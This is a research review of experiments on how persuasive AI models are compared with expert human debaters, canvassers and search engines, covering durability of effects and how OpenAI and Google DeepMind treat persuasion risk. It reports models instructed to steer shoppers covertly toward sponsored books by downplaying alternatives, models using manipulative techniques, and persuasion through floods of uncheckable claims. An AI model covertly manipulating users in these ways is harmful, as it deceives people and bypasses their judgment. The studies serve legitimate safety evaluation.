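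The AI's lead over the debaters fell by 1.9 points, from 6.0 in Study 1 to 4.1 in Study 2. The debaters' own effect rose by only 1.0 point, so the AI was apparently a little less persuasive in Study 2. Coaching may not explain all of the debaters' gain, because they had also had more practice, more paid research time and weeks longer to think about the issues. Study 2 had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, and 13 of the original 56 did not take part.

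Writing speed may explain why studying the AI helped the debaters so little. In Study 1, they took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply as long as the AI's would take more than eight minutes, so they had no time to write that much even though they could see what the AI would have written.

### Slowing the AI down

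Study 2 also tested the reverse, an AI limited to human speed. In this constrained AI condition, the researchers set the models to write replies about as long as the debaters' and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, with some random variation so that the timing looked natural.

Controlling the length was harder than adding the delay, because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely. Some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore aimed to match the debaters' average over the whole study instead of in each message, and reset each model's target every day:

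target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose the debaters averaged 54 words and a model has averaged 60 at the halfway point. Its new target is (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 48 words. If it averages 48 from then on, its overall average will be 54.

With these limits, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, so either side could have a small advantage. In the same study, the unconstrained AI beat the constrained version by 4.2 points. Most or all of the AI's advantage over the best human group therefore came from writing more, writing faster, or both.

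The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed because the researchers changed both together. Longer replies contain more arguments, while faster replies leave the other person less time to get bored, think of objections or get distracted. Testing long replies that arrive slowly and short replies that arrive at once would show which matters more.

The constrained AI may also have had a disadvantage unrelated to speed. Its instructions were to supply plenty of information, a strategy that earlier experiments had tested without such tight length limits. With about 50 words per reply, a different approach might work better, such as choosing the one fact most likely to matter to that person. The tie shows how one strategy performed under this limit, and a model trained to write short messages might have won.

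### The claim-density explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues think the important difference is information. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, a straight line relating the average persuasive effect to the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit was similar for the human conditions alone (0.89) and the AI conditions alone (0.90).

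After controlling for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically significant. Humans were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than an AI that made the same number of claims (interval −3.0 to 1.1).

Persuadees' ratings of their partners supported the same conclusion. People who talked to the constrained AI rated its arguments and how much they had learned from it nearly 12 points lower than people who talked to the unconstrained AI did. They rated how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was only 6 to 7 points lower, and they rated it 7.5 points more humanlike.

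These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. As in the 2025 experiments, the fit describes condition averages, not individual people. Averaging over hundreds of conversations cancels out most individual differences, which usually makes correlations much higher. The human fit rests on only four groups, and the groups that made more claims also had more skill, preparation or money at stake.

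The number of claims is again hard to separate from the number of words, since the AI's replies were more than five times as long as the debaters'. The constraint cut the AI's messages to less than a fifth of their length but its claims only to about a third, so the short replies made more claims per word. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have kept some of its advantage over the debaters.

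A rough calculation suggests that the debaters got more persuasion out of each claim than the AI did. Coaching added about 1.6 claims, a 54% increase, so the returning debaters must have made about three claims per conversation before it and between four and five afterwards. The constrained AI made about 12. If each doubling of claims adds the same number of points, the results for the Study 1 debaters (3 claims, 8.3 points) and the unconstrained AI (37 claims, 13.9 points) imply about 1.5 points per doubling. That rate predicts about 9.3 points for the coached debaters, close to the 9.7 they achieved, but about 11.4 for the constrained AI, which also achieved 9.7. When the researchers included the constrained AI in their own model, the estimate changed to a human advantage of 1.4 points at equal numbers of claims, just short of significance (−0.1 to 3.0).

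Whether the claims were true seems to have mattered little. The revised version reports that the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and that persuadees could not spot the false ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI persuasion could leave people better informed if its claims are accurate, and that political advocacy by humans is often misleading too. But their results give little reason to expect that listeners will reject false claims on their own.

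Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as getting around that process by deceiving them. But someone given 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check many of them, so a model that makes more claims may move from persuading to misleading without anyone in the conversation noticing.

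### Whether equal speed is the fair comparison

Commentators disagreed about how to read the tie. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the overall results "definitive" and described the limits on the AI as artificial. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose model did best in the experiments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, accepted that the AI reliably won but stressed that the conditions were contrived. Linch described Study 2 as adding help for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two sides were level.

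That description is a little unfair to the researchers. They set the limits at the speed and message length they had measured among the debaters in Study 1, rather than tightening them until the AI stopped winning. The daily adjustments corrected how much the AI wrote, not how persuasive it was.

The case for equal speed is that it separates skill from the amount each side can say. A test of whether a model understands people better than an expert, or chooses or words arguments better, should give both sides the same space and time, as debating competitions do. Under these conditions, the AI matched some of the world's best debaters, who had prepared for weeks, even though it had no time to research the issues. Even when slowed, it was much more persuasive than the random laypeople.

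The case against equal speed is that writing quickly is part of what the model can do, and a campaign, charity or fraudster trying to change as many minds as possible has no reason to slow it down. The limits also remove only one difference between the two sides. The AI can talk to thousands of people at once for a few cents each, while 14 minutes of a debater's time cost about £7 at the experiment's rate, before bonuses.

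However, the same argument about real life also favors the humans. An expert outside the experiment could paste in prepared answers, send a link to a report, work with a team, or use an AI model to draft replies. The platform's ban on pasting hindered most of this. The unconstrained comparison therefore lets the AI use its natural advantages but denies the humans some of theirs, while the constrained one takes away the AI's. A campaign might instead have to choose between an AI alone and an expert using AI, which neither comparison tests.

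Which comparison is fair depends on the claim being tested. The unconstrained result is strong evidence that a model moves opinion further than an expert in a typed conversation lasting the same amount of time. The constrained result is the relevant one for whether models have discovered better ways of changing minds than humans know, and it gives no support for that claim. The models did better by delivering a great deal of relevant material before the other person had time to lose interest.

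### How far the results carry

All the conversations were in text, which suits a model that writes hundreds of words at a time. Experts who type can't use their voice, face or presence, which canvassers in particular rely on. It is uncertain whether using them would have closed the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues point to recent experiments in which video had only a small advantage over text in political messages, and in which adding attentive listening to video conversations did not make people more persuasive. But those experiments did not compare humans with models.

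The persuaders and persuadees were also strangers who would never meet again, so the persuaders couldn't build the reputation or relationship that people often rely on to change minds. This affects both humans and models, but probably hurts humans more, because a local doctor, priest or union representative starts with trust that an unknown chatbot doesn't have.

Nobody told persuadees whether their partner was human. This makes the comparison cleaner because they could not favor one kind of partner on principle, but they may have guessed. A 294-word reply that arrives within a second is a strong hint, and people in the 2024 GPT-4 debates agreed more with opponents they believed were AI. The constrained AI's higher ratings for humanlike conversation suggest that it was harder to identify. Part of the 4.2 points it lost could therefore come from people no longer assuming that it had a machine's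 knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This suggests that such beliefs have a small effect, though the research tested messages, not long conversations.

All ten issues concerned the UK. Nine were about its laws and institutions, and the tenth was about its position on a peace deal in Ukraine. The debaters chose the statements they expected to argue for most persuasively, so the selection should, if anything, favor the humans. But there are plenty of public facts about all ten issues. On a question with few facts to cite, such as whom to trust in a local dispute, a persuader who can produce 37 claims in a conversation may have a much smaller advantage.

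Linch has a different reason to doubt that the results hold outside experiments. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include deception, building relationships, mass communication and shaping what people pay attention to, and puts current models somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Linch's main reason is that AI persuasion seems to have had much less impact in the real world than the experiments would imply. This is a good reason not to generalize from one kind of conversation, but it is weak evidence about how persuasive models are in those conversations. A persuader's impact also depends on whether anyone uses it and whether people listen, which Simon considers the harder part, so a model could be more persuasive than any expert in conversation and still have little impact. Few campaigns have published tests of their chatbots, so a lack of visible effects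 may also mean that nobody has measured them.

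## From opinions to actions, and how long the effects last

Changing a rating on a 0–100 scale commits a person to nothing, and they can change it back the next day. Campaigns, charities and companies usually want people to do something, such as sign, give, vote or buy. Three studies from 2026 measured actions like these, and several others contacted participants again weeks or months after the conversation to see how much of the effect remained.

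### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each persuadee was assigned one of eight real petitions from campaigning organizations, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. A model tried for about seven minutes to get the person to sign, without revealing this aim. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

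To sign, people who said they were willing had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The table shows how much more the persuaded group did than the control group.

| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
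| Directed charity money to the petition's organization instead of an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own study bonus given to the organization | +4.9 pp | – |
| Clicks on a dull task that raised money for the organization (maximum 100) | +2.3 | – |

The clicking result is the weakest, because it is no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty is excluded. The effects on signing are large, and the researchers report that these effects match or exceed those in many earlier experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers. But those experiments differed widely, and the petition study had no human persuaders, so we can't tell from it whether a person would have collected fewer signatures.

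The March experiment used newer models, two new petitions and prompts designed to get people to act. Those prompts don't explain all of the increase. Both experiments also used a prompt that told the model to give facts about the issue, and its effect rose from 12 points to about 16.

Some participants may have signed the petition to please the researchers, though this is less likely than with a rating because they had to give a real name and email address. The researchers also point out that participants were paid for their attention and that signing a petition takes little effort compared with something like getting vaccinated.

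### Opinions and actions moved separately

The researchers also measured how far people's support for the petition moved on a seven-point scale. The models and prompts that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, although they should have if people sign because they have changed their minds. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight prompts in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero.

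These correlations alone are weak evidence that opinions and actions are unrelated. With only eight prompts, a correlation of 0.18 has a confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link could still exist. The prompts also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any link harder to detect.

The results for the information prompt are more convincing because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts. In the first experiment, this prompt increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. But it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the random prompts. In the second experiment, it was again among the best prompts for changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures of all eight. Similarly, in the first experiment, people's reports of how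 much they had learned predicted which versions changed opinions most (a correlation of 0.87) but not which collected the most signatures (−0.15).

The best prompt for signatures (+23.7 points) described all the strategies and let the model choose among them. The second best told the model to help the person plan when and how to act (+21.2), and the third told it to lead the person step by step from shared values to an explicit pledge (+20.6). Even the information prompt added 16.2 points, so the choice of strategy mattered much less for signatures than for opinions.

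One explanation is that the conversations changed opinions and prompted signatures mainly in different people. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. Twenty facts about trees will do little to change the opinion of someone who already wants more protection for them, but that person may not yet have signed a petition.

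In the earlier comparisons, the AI that changed policy opinions more than debaters and canvassers did used the information prompt, which is poorly suited to mobilization. Those results therefore don't show that the AI would also be better than humans at getting people to act.

### Raising money against professional fundraisers

In their fourth expert experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The experiment tried to persuade 2,888 people, who each had a text conversation with Claude or a canvasser or, in the control group, discussed a non-political topic with a model. Each person then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The researchers prompted Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked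 in the petition study.

People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than the control group did (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p each. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more than the control group (1.5 to 11.6). Claude's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1). The researchers describe Claude as more than three times as effective, but the canvassers' effect is so uncertain that the true ratio could be well below or above three. Claude got more people to give (6.0 points more than the canvassers did) and got larger gifts from those who gave.

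Afterwards, persuadees rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion strategies that the researchers asked about. The biggest gap was in helping them plan to donate, which was not the strategy in Claude's prompt. As the researchers note, these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, so they are weak evidence of how Claude persuaded them.

Participants could give at most £1, and the money came from a bonus they had just received, which is easier to part with than savings. In AppcoUK's real campaigns for the charity, 22,583 donors gave £824,297, or about £36.50 each. At the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and raised an extra 7p. The experiment shows that Claude was better at influencing a real decision with little at stake. It doesn't show who would be better at getting someone to commit to a monthly payment,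 and the canvassers couldn't talk to people in person, as they usually do.

### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could influence what people choose when shopping. The study asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to pick a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495 real titles. Some used a search engine, and others talked to one of five frontier models. Software secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so without any influence, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

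| How people looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

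The chat format alone made little difference, and the large increase appeared only when the model tried to persuade. The warning and labels reduced the effect, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The models relied heavily on playing down the alternatives. They added caveats about books that were not sponsored or described them in a few flat words, and wrote on average 67 more words about each sponsored book. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the models used these tactics more, but the researchers did not randomly assign the tactics, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the choices. The models also used less analytical language to describe sponsored books, another sign that they can influence people without dense facts.

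After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people a chatbot had tried to persuade, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction. However, most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so the chatbots may have been influencing a choice that few participants cared much about.

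This study compared AI with a search engine, so "nearly triple" doesn't describe a lead over human salespeople. A bookseller given the same instructions might also have done far better than a list of search results.

### How much of an effect remains

Several of the experiments on opinions and conspiracy beliefs, and a study of an AI tutor, measured whether the effects lasted. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. One group discussed their most strongly held myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to correct it. A second group read a textbook-style passage about their myth, and a control group chatted with the model about something else.

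| What the conversation changed | Time to follow-up | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on UK policies (GPT-4o) | 1 month | – | – | 36–42% |
| Preference between US presidential candidates | 1 month | 3.9 points | 1.3 points | about a third |
| Support for a US immigration policy | 5 weeks | 0.36 on a five-point scale | – | about 57% |
| Belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories | 5 weeks | 13.1 points | – | 49% |
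| Belief in a conspiracy theory the person had named | 2 months | 16.8 points | no measurable decay | about 100% |
| Belief in a psychology myth | 2 months | 36.6 points | 20.0 points | 55% |
| Opinions on UK policies (several 2025–26 models) | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Opinions on UK policies (human persuaders) | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |
| Donations to Save the Children (Claude or canvassers) | 4.5 months | 21.3 or 6.6 points | not detectable | – |

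The GPT-4 debates, the Reddit experiment and the quiz are missing because nobody followed up with the people being persuaded. These studies produced some of the best-known claims that AI out-persuades people, but we don't know whether any of the changes they recorded lasted even a day.

For the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their expert experiments to answer again. In the three studies of opinions, 2,782 people did, a median of 10 months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen by 11 points but was still above zero (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable (−1.1 to 1.9).

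Two other studies found no decline, but they followed people for only two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a conversation with an AI made participants more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and the gain was the same size 14 days later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports moral judgments that were still shifted after two weeks, in a sample of about 50 people. Two weeks is probably too short to tell whether these effects last. People's belief in their myth was as low ten days after talking to the AI tutor as it was immediately afterwards, but by two months it had begun to rise again.

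### Why the figures differ

Some of the differences come from when the effects were measured. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 60% of the effect on policy opinions had gone after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 1% would have been left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 14% in the September follow-up is much more than that. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

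How long the effect lasts probably also depends on the type of opinion. A claim such as "we use only 10% of our brains" is true or false, and someone who has learned why it is false has little reason to believe it again. An opinion on immigration or the pension age also depends on values, and people keep hearing arguments for the other side in the news. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of belief directly.

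The measured effect can also shrink because belief falls in the control group. In the two months after the tutoring, average belief in the myth rose from 52 to 57 points among people who had talked to the tutor, and fell from 85 to 75 in the control group, where nobody had tried to change it. The control group's decline therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the lost effect. It probably happened because the researchers had picked the myth each person rated highest, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower when people are asked again. Rabb and colleagues saw a similar decline in their control group in the study of antisemitic theories.

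The result for people's own conspiracy theories looks less exceptional when all three studies of factual belief are compared on the same measure. Costello and colleagues found no decay when they measured how much belief had changed since the end of the conversation. By that measure, people who talked to the AI tutor kept 88% of their initial drop in belief after two months, and those in the antisemitism study kept about four-fifths after five weeks.

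Some people also did not answer the follow-up. About 86% of participants came back in the conspiracy study and 87% in the tutor study, but only 69% of persuadees did in the expert experiments' three opinion studies. If people whose opinions had reverted were less willing to answer again, the published figures are too high. The return rate was about the same in the AI and human conditions, and the AI's lead held when the researchers adjusted for who was missing. Dropout is therefore less of a problem for the comparison between AI and humans than for the estimated size of either effect.

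The September follow-up was not preregistered either, because the researchers added it after they knew the original results. They kept the statistical models they had registered and changed only the outcome, which left them less room to choose a favorable analysis.

As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, participants' wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the 1.9 points that lasted for months. But it could explain some of the 11 points that disappeared.

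A donation can outlast the persuasion that produced it. Four and a half months after the first choice, the researchers gave persuadees a new £1 bonus and asked them to choose again. The earlier conversation made no detectable difference to the new choice, but the charity still had the money from the first one. A signature or a vote also stands after the effect fades. An effect that disappears in a week may therefore be enough for a fundraiser, though it is of little use to someone trying to shift public opinion.

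### Whether the lead over humans lasts

An AI's effect can outlast its lead over other persuaders, and the AI can also keep its lead after almost all of its own effect and theirs has faded. Of the experiments in the table, only the expert ones followed up people who had talked to human persuaders, so they are the only direct evidence on whether an AI's lead over humans lasts.

The AI's lead over the human persuaders lasted, but barely. It was 5.6 points straight after the conversation and 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4) five to ten months later, about a quarter of its original size. The interval for the lead is narrower than the intervals for the AI's and the humans' separate effects because it comes from comparing the two groups directly, without relying on the smaller control group.

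The AI's effect was less than twice the humans' straight after the conversation, but nearly five times as large at the follow-up (1.9 points against 0.4). The larger ratio is misleading, since it rose only because the human effect had fallen almost to zero. The 14% and 5% retention figures are also very uncertain, and the researchers claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

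There was no sign that the AI's effects faded faster than the humans'. This was a little surprising, because the AI's long, fast messages may have given people less chance to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. For donations, any lead that remained was too small to detect (1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0).

The AI tutor was compared with a textbook passage, not a human teacher. Belief in the myth was 9.8 points lower after the conversation than after the passage, 12.2 points lower at ten days and 8.1 points lower at two months. Corbett and Tangen describe the two groups as converging because the two-month difference was no longer statistically significant (interval −1.1 to 17.3). But that difference was less than 2 points smaller than on the first day, and with about 100 people in each group, the sample was too small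 to distinguish a moderate lead from none. Both groups still believed the myth less than the control group did.

The passages in this study were about as long as the conversations, unlike in the 2025 comparison of nine-minute chats with 200-word messages. The tutor's lead therefore suggests that conversation has some advantage beyond the amount of text. The study does not isolate the effect of conversation, though, because the tutor responded to each person's own reasons for believing the myth, whereas the passages explained the science and addressed the myth only indirectly.

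### Repeated conversations

All these figures describe the effect that remains after one conversation, or after a few on different issues. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same case many times, which might maintain the effect, add to it, or teach the person to ignore the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effects of repeated exposure as a question for future research, and there is little evidence so far.

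Kalla's eight-week experiment is the study closest to ordinary use, and its covert chatbot barely changed users' political views. The chatbot made its arguments only when a relevant topic came up, so users may not have seen them often.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed them with GPT-4o, which argued for the correct answer. Their accuracy rose by 22 points in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third, so they did not become harder to persuade. In the quiz experiment, by contrast, people complied less with Claude as the quiz went on, perhaps because Claude was lying half the time.

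However, the participants did not learn to spot fake news for themselves. When they judged new items without help at the end of a session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. The study had no group that worked without the AI throughout, and tiredness at the end of a session may explain part of the decline. If the result holds up, repeated conversations could make people rely more on the persuader without its arguments having a lasting effect.

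Larger studies are beginning to appear. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), 287 people returned after two months for a second conversation with an AI avatar that promoted sustainable products. According to the paper, a lasting effect on one kind of purchase doesn't necessarily mean a lasting change in people's wider environmental attitudes.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults, each of whom talked to one model about one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants reported how far their opinion had changed. Other researchers can look for trends in the data, but these self-reports are weaker evidence than ratings taken before and after a conversation, and there is no control group because every participant discussed one of the three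 topics with a model. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, so any trend will describe the minority who were willing to keep coming back.

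## Whether persuasion was a superhuman peak

On October 25, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have very strange consequences. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. The first results from live debates between GPT-4 and people came about five months after it.

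Altman compared persuasion only with general intelligence. He did not say that it would come before other specialized abilities, such as chess, where programs had been beating the best human players since the 1990s. His post therefore doesn't make the stronger claim that persuasion was an early peak, an ability in which models passed humans while still weak at many others. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said that 2025 had proved him right. But the experiments published by then had shown models beating paid crowd workers, and nobody had yet published a live comparison with experts.

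Altman's concern was partly that AI might persuade people by accident. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview with Conversations with Tyler, he explains why this worries him more than a deliberate takeover. Almost all the experiments on persuasion instructed a model to change someone's mind, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

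### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI at first treated persuasion as one of its most serious risks. The original beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each from low to critical. A model would be critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

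OpenAI rated its models' persuasiveness using archived threads from r/ChangeMyView. Models wrote replies to old posts, and graders rated how persuasive each reply was without knowing who had written it. OpenAI then calculated how often a random model reply would score higher than a random human one, and reported this as a percentile. In its January 2025 system card for o3-mini, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all fell between the 80th and 90th percentiles. It said it had not seen clear superhuman performance, which it defined as above the 95th percentile.

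These percentiles rank individual replies rather than users. Many human replies on the forum are hasty, so a user who always wrote carefully would also score well above the 50th percentile. The graders also weren't the people the replies were meant to persuade. The University of Zurich team's 99th percentile on the same forum ranked users by how often they earned deltas, so comparing the two figures can't show whether the models improved between the tests.

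In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify for tracking, a risk must meet five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to the harm;
- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
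- severe: the harm would reach the scale described above;
- net new: nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without saying which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaces the persuasion category with the company's rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

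OpenAI's best argument rests on the last criterion. Most of a shift in opinion disappears within months, and opponents can answer a misleading campaign while it is running. But an election result stands even if voters later change their minds. The argument that the risk is not "net new" is weaker. Propaganda is old, but in 2021 nobody could hold a million individual conversations for a few cents each.

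The new version also has a second list, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but need more research. It includes nuclear risks and deliberate underperformance on tests, but not persuasion. One kind of persuasion is still covered indirectly, because the entry on long-range autonomy includes social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker access or information.

Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue, or fold it into its usage rules. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI was considering only ordinary, reversible harms, and that the harms would not stay that way as models improved. Experiments so far have found ordinary effects, but they can't rule out worse ones from stronger models.

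### Google DeepMind's threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Under the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in specified high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent.

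Google DeepMind recommends the same level of protection against theft for such a model as for one that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It argues against anything stricter because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI gave similar reasons for leaving persuasion out of its framework altogether. The companies' main disagreement is over whether a slow danger that people can resist belongs in a framework for severe harm.

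Neither OpenAI's old critical level nor Google DeepMind's threshold depends on beating humans. A model could persuade people better than a champion debater without causing harm on a severe scale, and a model no more persuasive than an average person could cause such harm because someone could run millions of copies of it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of the first tests against the threshold. Of 610 participants recruited through Prolific, 421 talked to a model that was told to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether people were willing to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used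 manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was no evidence that this made it more effective. The company concluded that the model was not close to the threshold.

The test included no human persuaders, so it can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was superhuman at persuasion. Flashcards are a weak comparison, and with a group of 421, a modest improvement between two models could easily go undetected.

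The company later released results from a larger program of nine studies with over 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, on subjects that included simulated investments and dietary supplements (King 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). The models were least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. King cautions that behavior in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behavior in real life.

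Other developers have also kept the category. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company tests, alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

### Assessments from outside the companies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, concluded that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs in experiments. It also concluded that people had used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. The report predates the comparison with champion debaters, which appeared in June.

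The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, funded the expert experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and five of the eight researchers work there. They concluded that frontier models are more persuasive than experts in text. The institute withholds most of the transcripts from outsiders, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could train a persuasive model on transcripts labelled with how people's opinions changed.

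### Five meanings of "superhuman"

Much of the disagreement about these results comes from the word "superhuman", which people use in at least five ways.

| Better than | Best evidence | Date of conversations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average person | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against paid crowd workers, then several models against laypeople chosen to represent the UK | February 2025 and late 2025 | Met |
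| 99 in 100 people | Several models against tournament winners and elite debaters | Late 2025 | Probably met, in text |
| Every individual tested | The same models against 275 people | Late 2025 | Probably met, in text |
| Experts at equal speed and length | Slowed models against coached debaters | Late 2025 | Not met, a tie |
| People in every medium | None | – | Untested |

The 2024 results for GPT-4 are not good evidence even for the lowest standard, because the human persuaders it was compared with moved people away from the side the persuaders were arguing for.

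The 99th percentile threshold comes from *Levels of AGI* by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems. It calls a system "virtuoso" if it matches the top 1% of skilled people, and "superhuman" only if it outperforms everyone. Placing an AI at a percentile requires knowing how much persuasive ability varies between people, which nobody has measured well, but the expert experiments allow a rough calculation. Random laypeople moved opinion by 4.7 points on average, and the estimated standard deviation between persuaders in the same group was about 0.7. If ability follows a normal distribution, a layperson at the 99th percentile would move opinion by about 6.3 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The true standard deviation would have to be about 4 points for that person to match the AI.

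However, the winners of the persuasion tournament averaged 7.2 points, more than the calculation predicts for someone in the top 1%. Their better pay and extra practice probably help explain this, and the most persuasive people alive may have had years of both.

Beating every person tested also doesn't establish that an AI can beat every human. In chess, beating the top player in the worldwide ranking is enough, but persuasion has no such ranking. Debating titles are a poor substitute because they are based on judges' decisions rather than changes of opinion. The elite debaters moved opinion only 1.1 points further than the tournament winners, a gap that could be due to chance.

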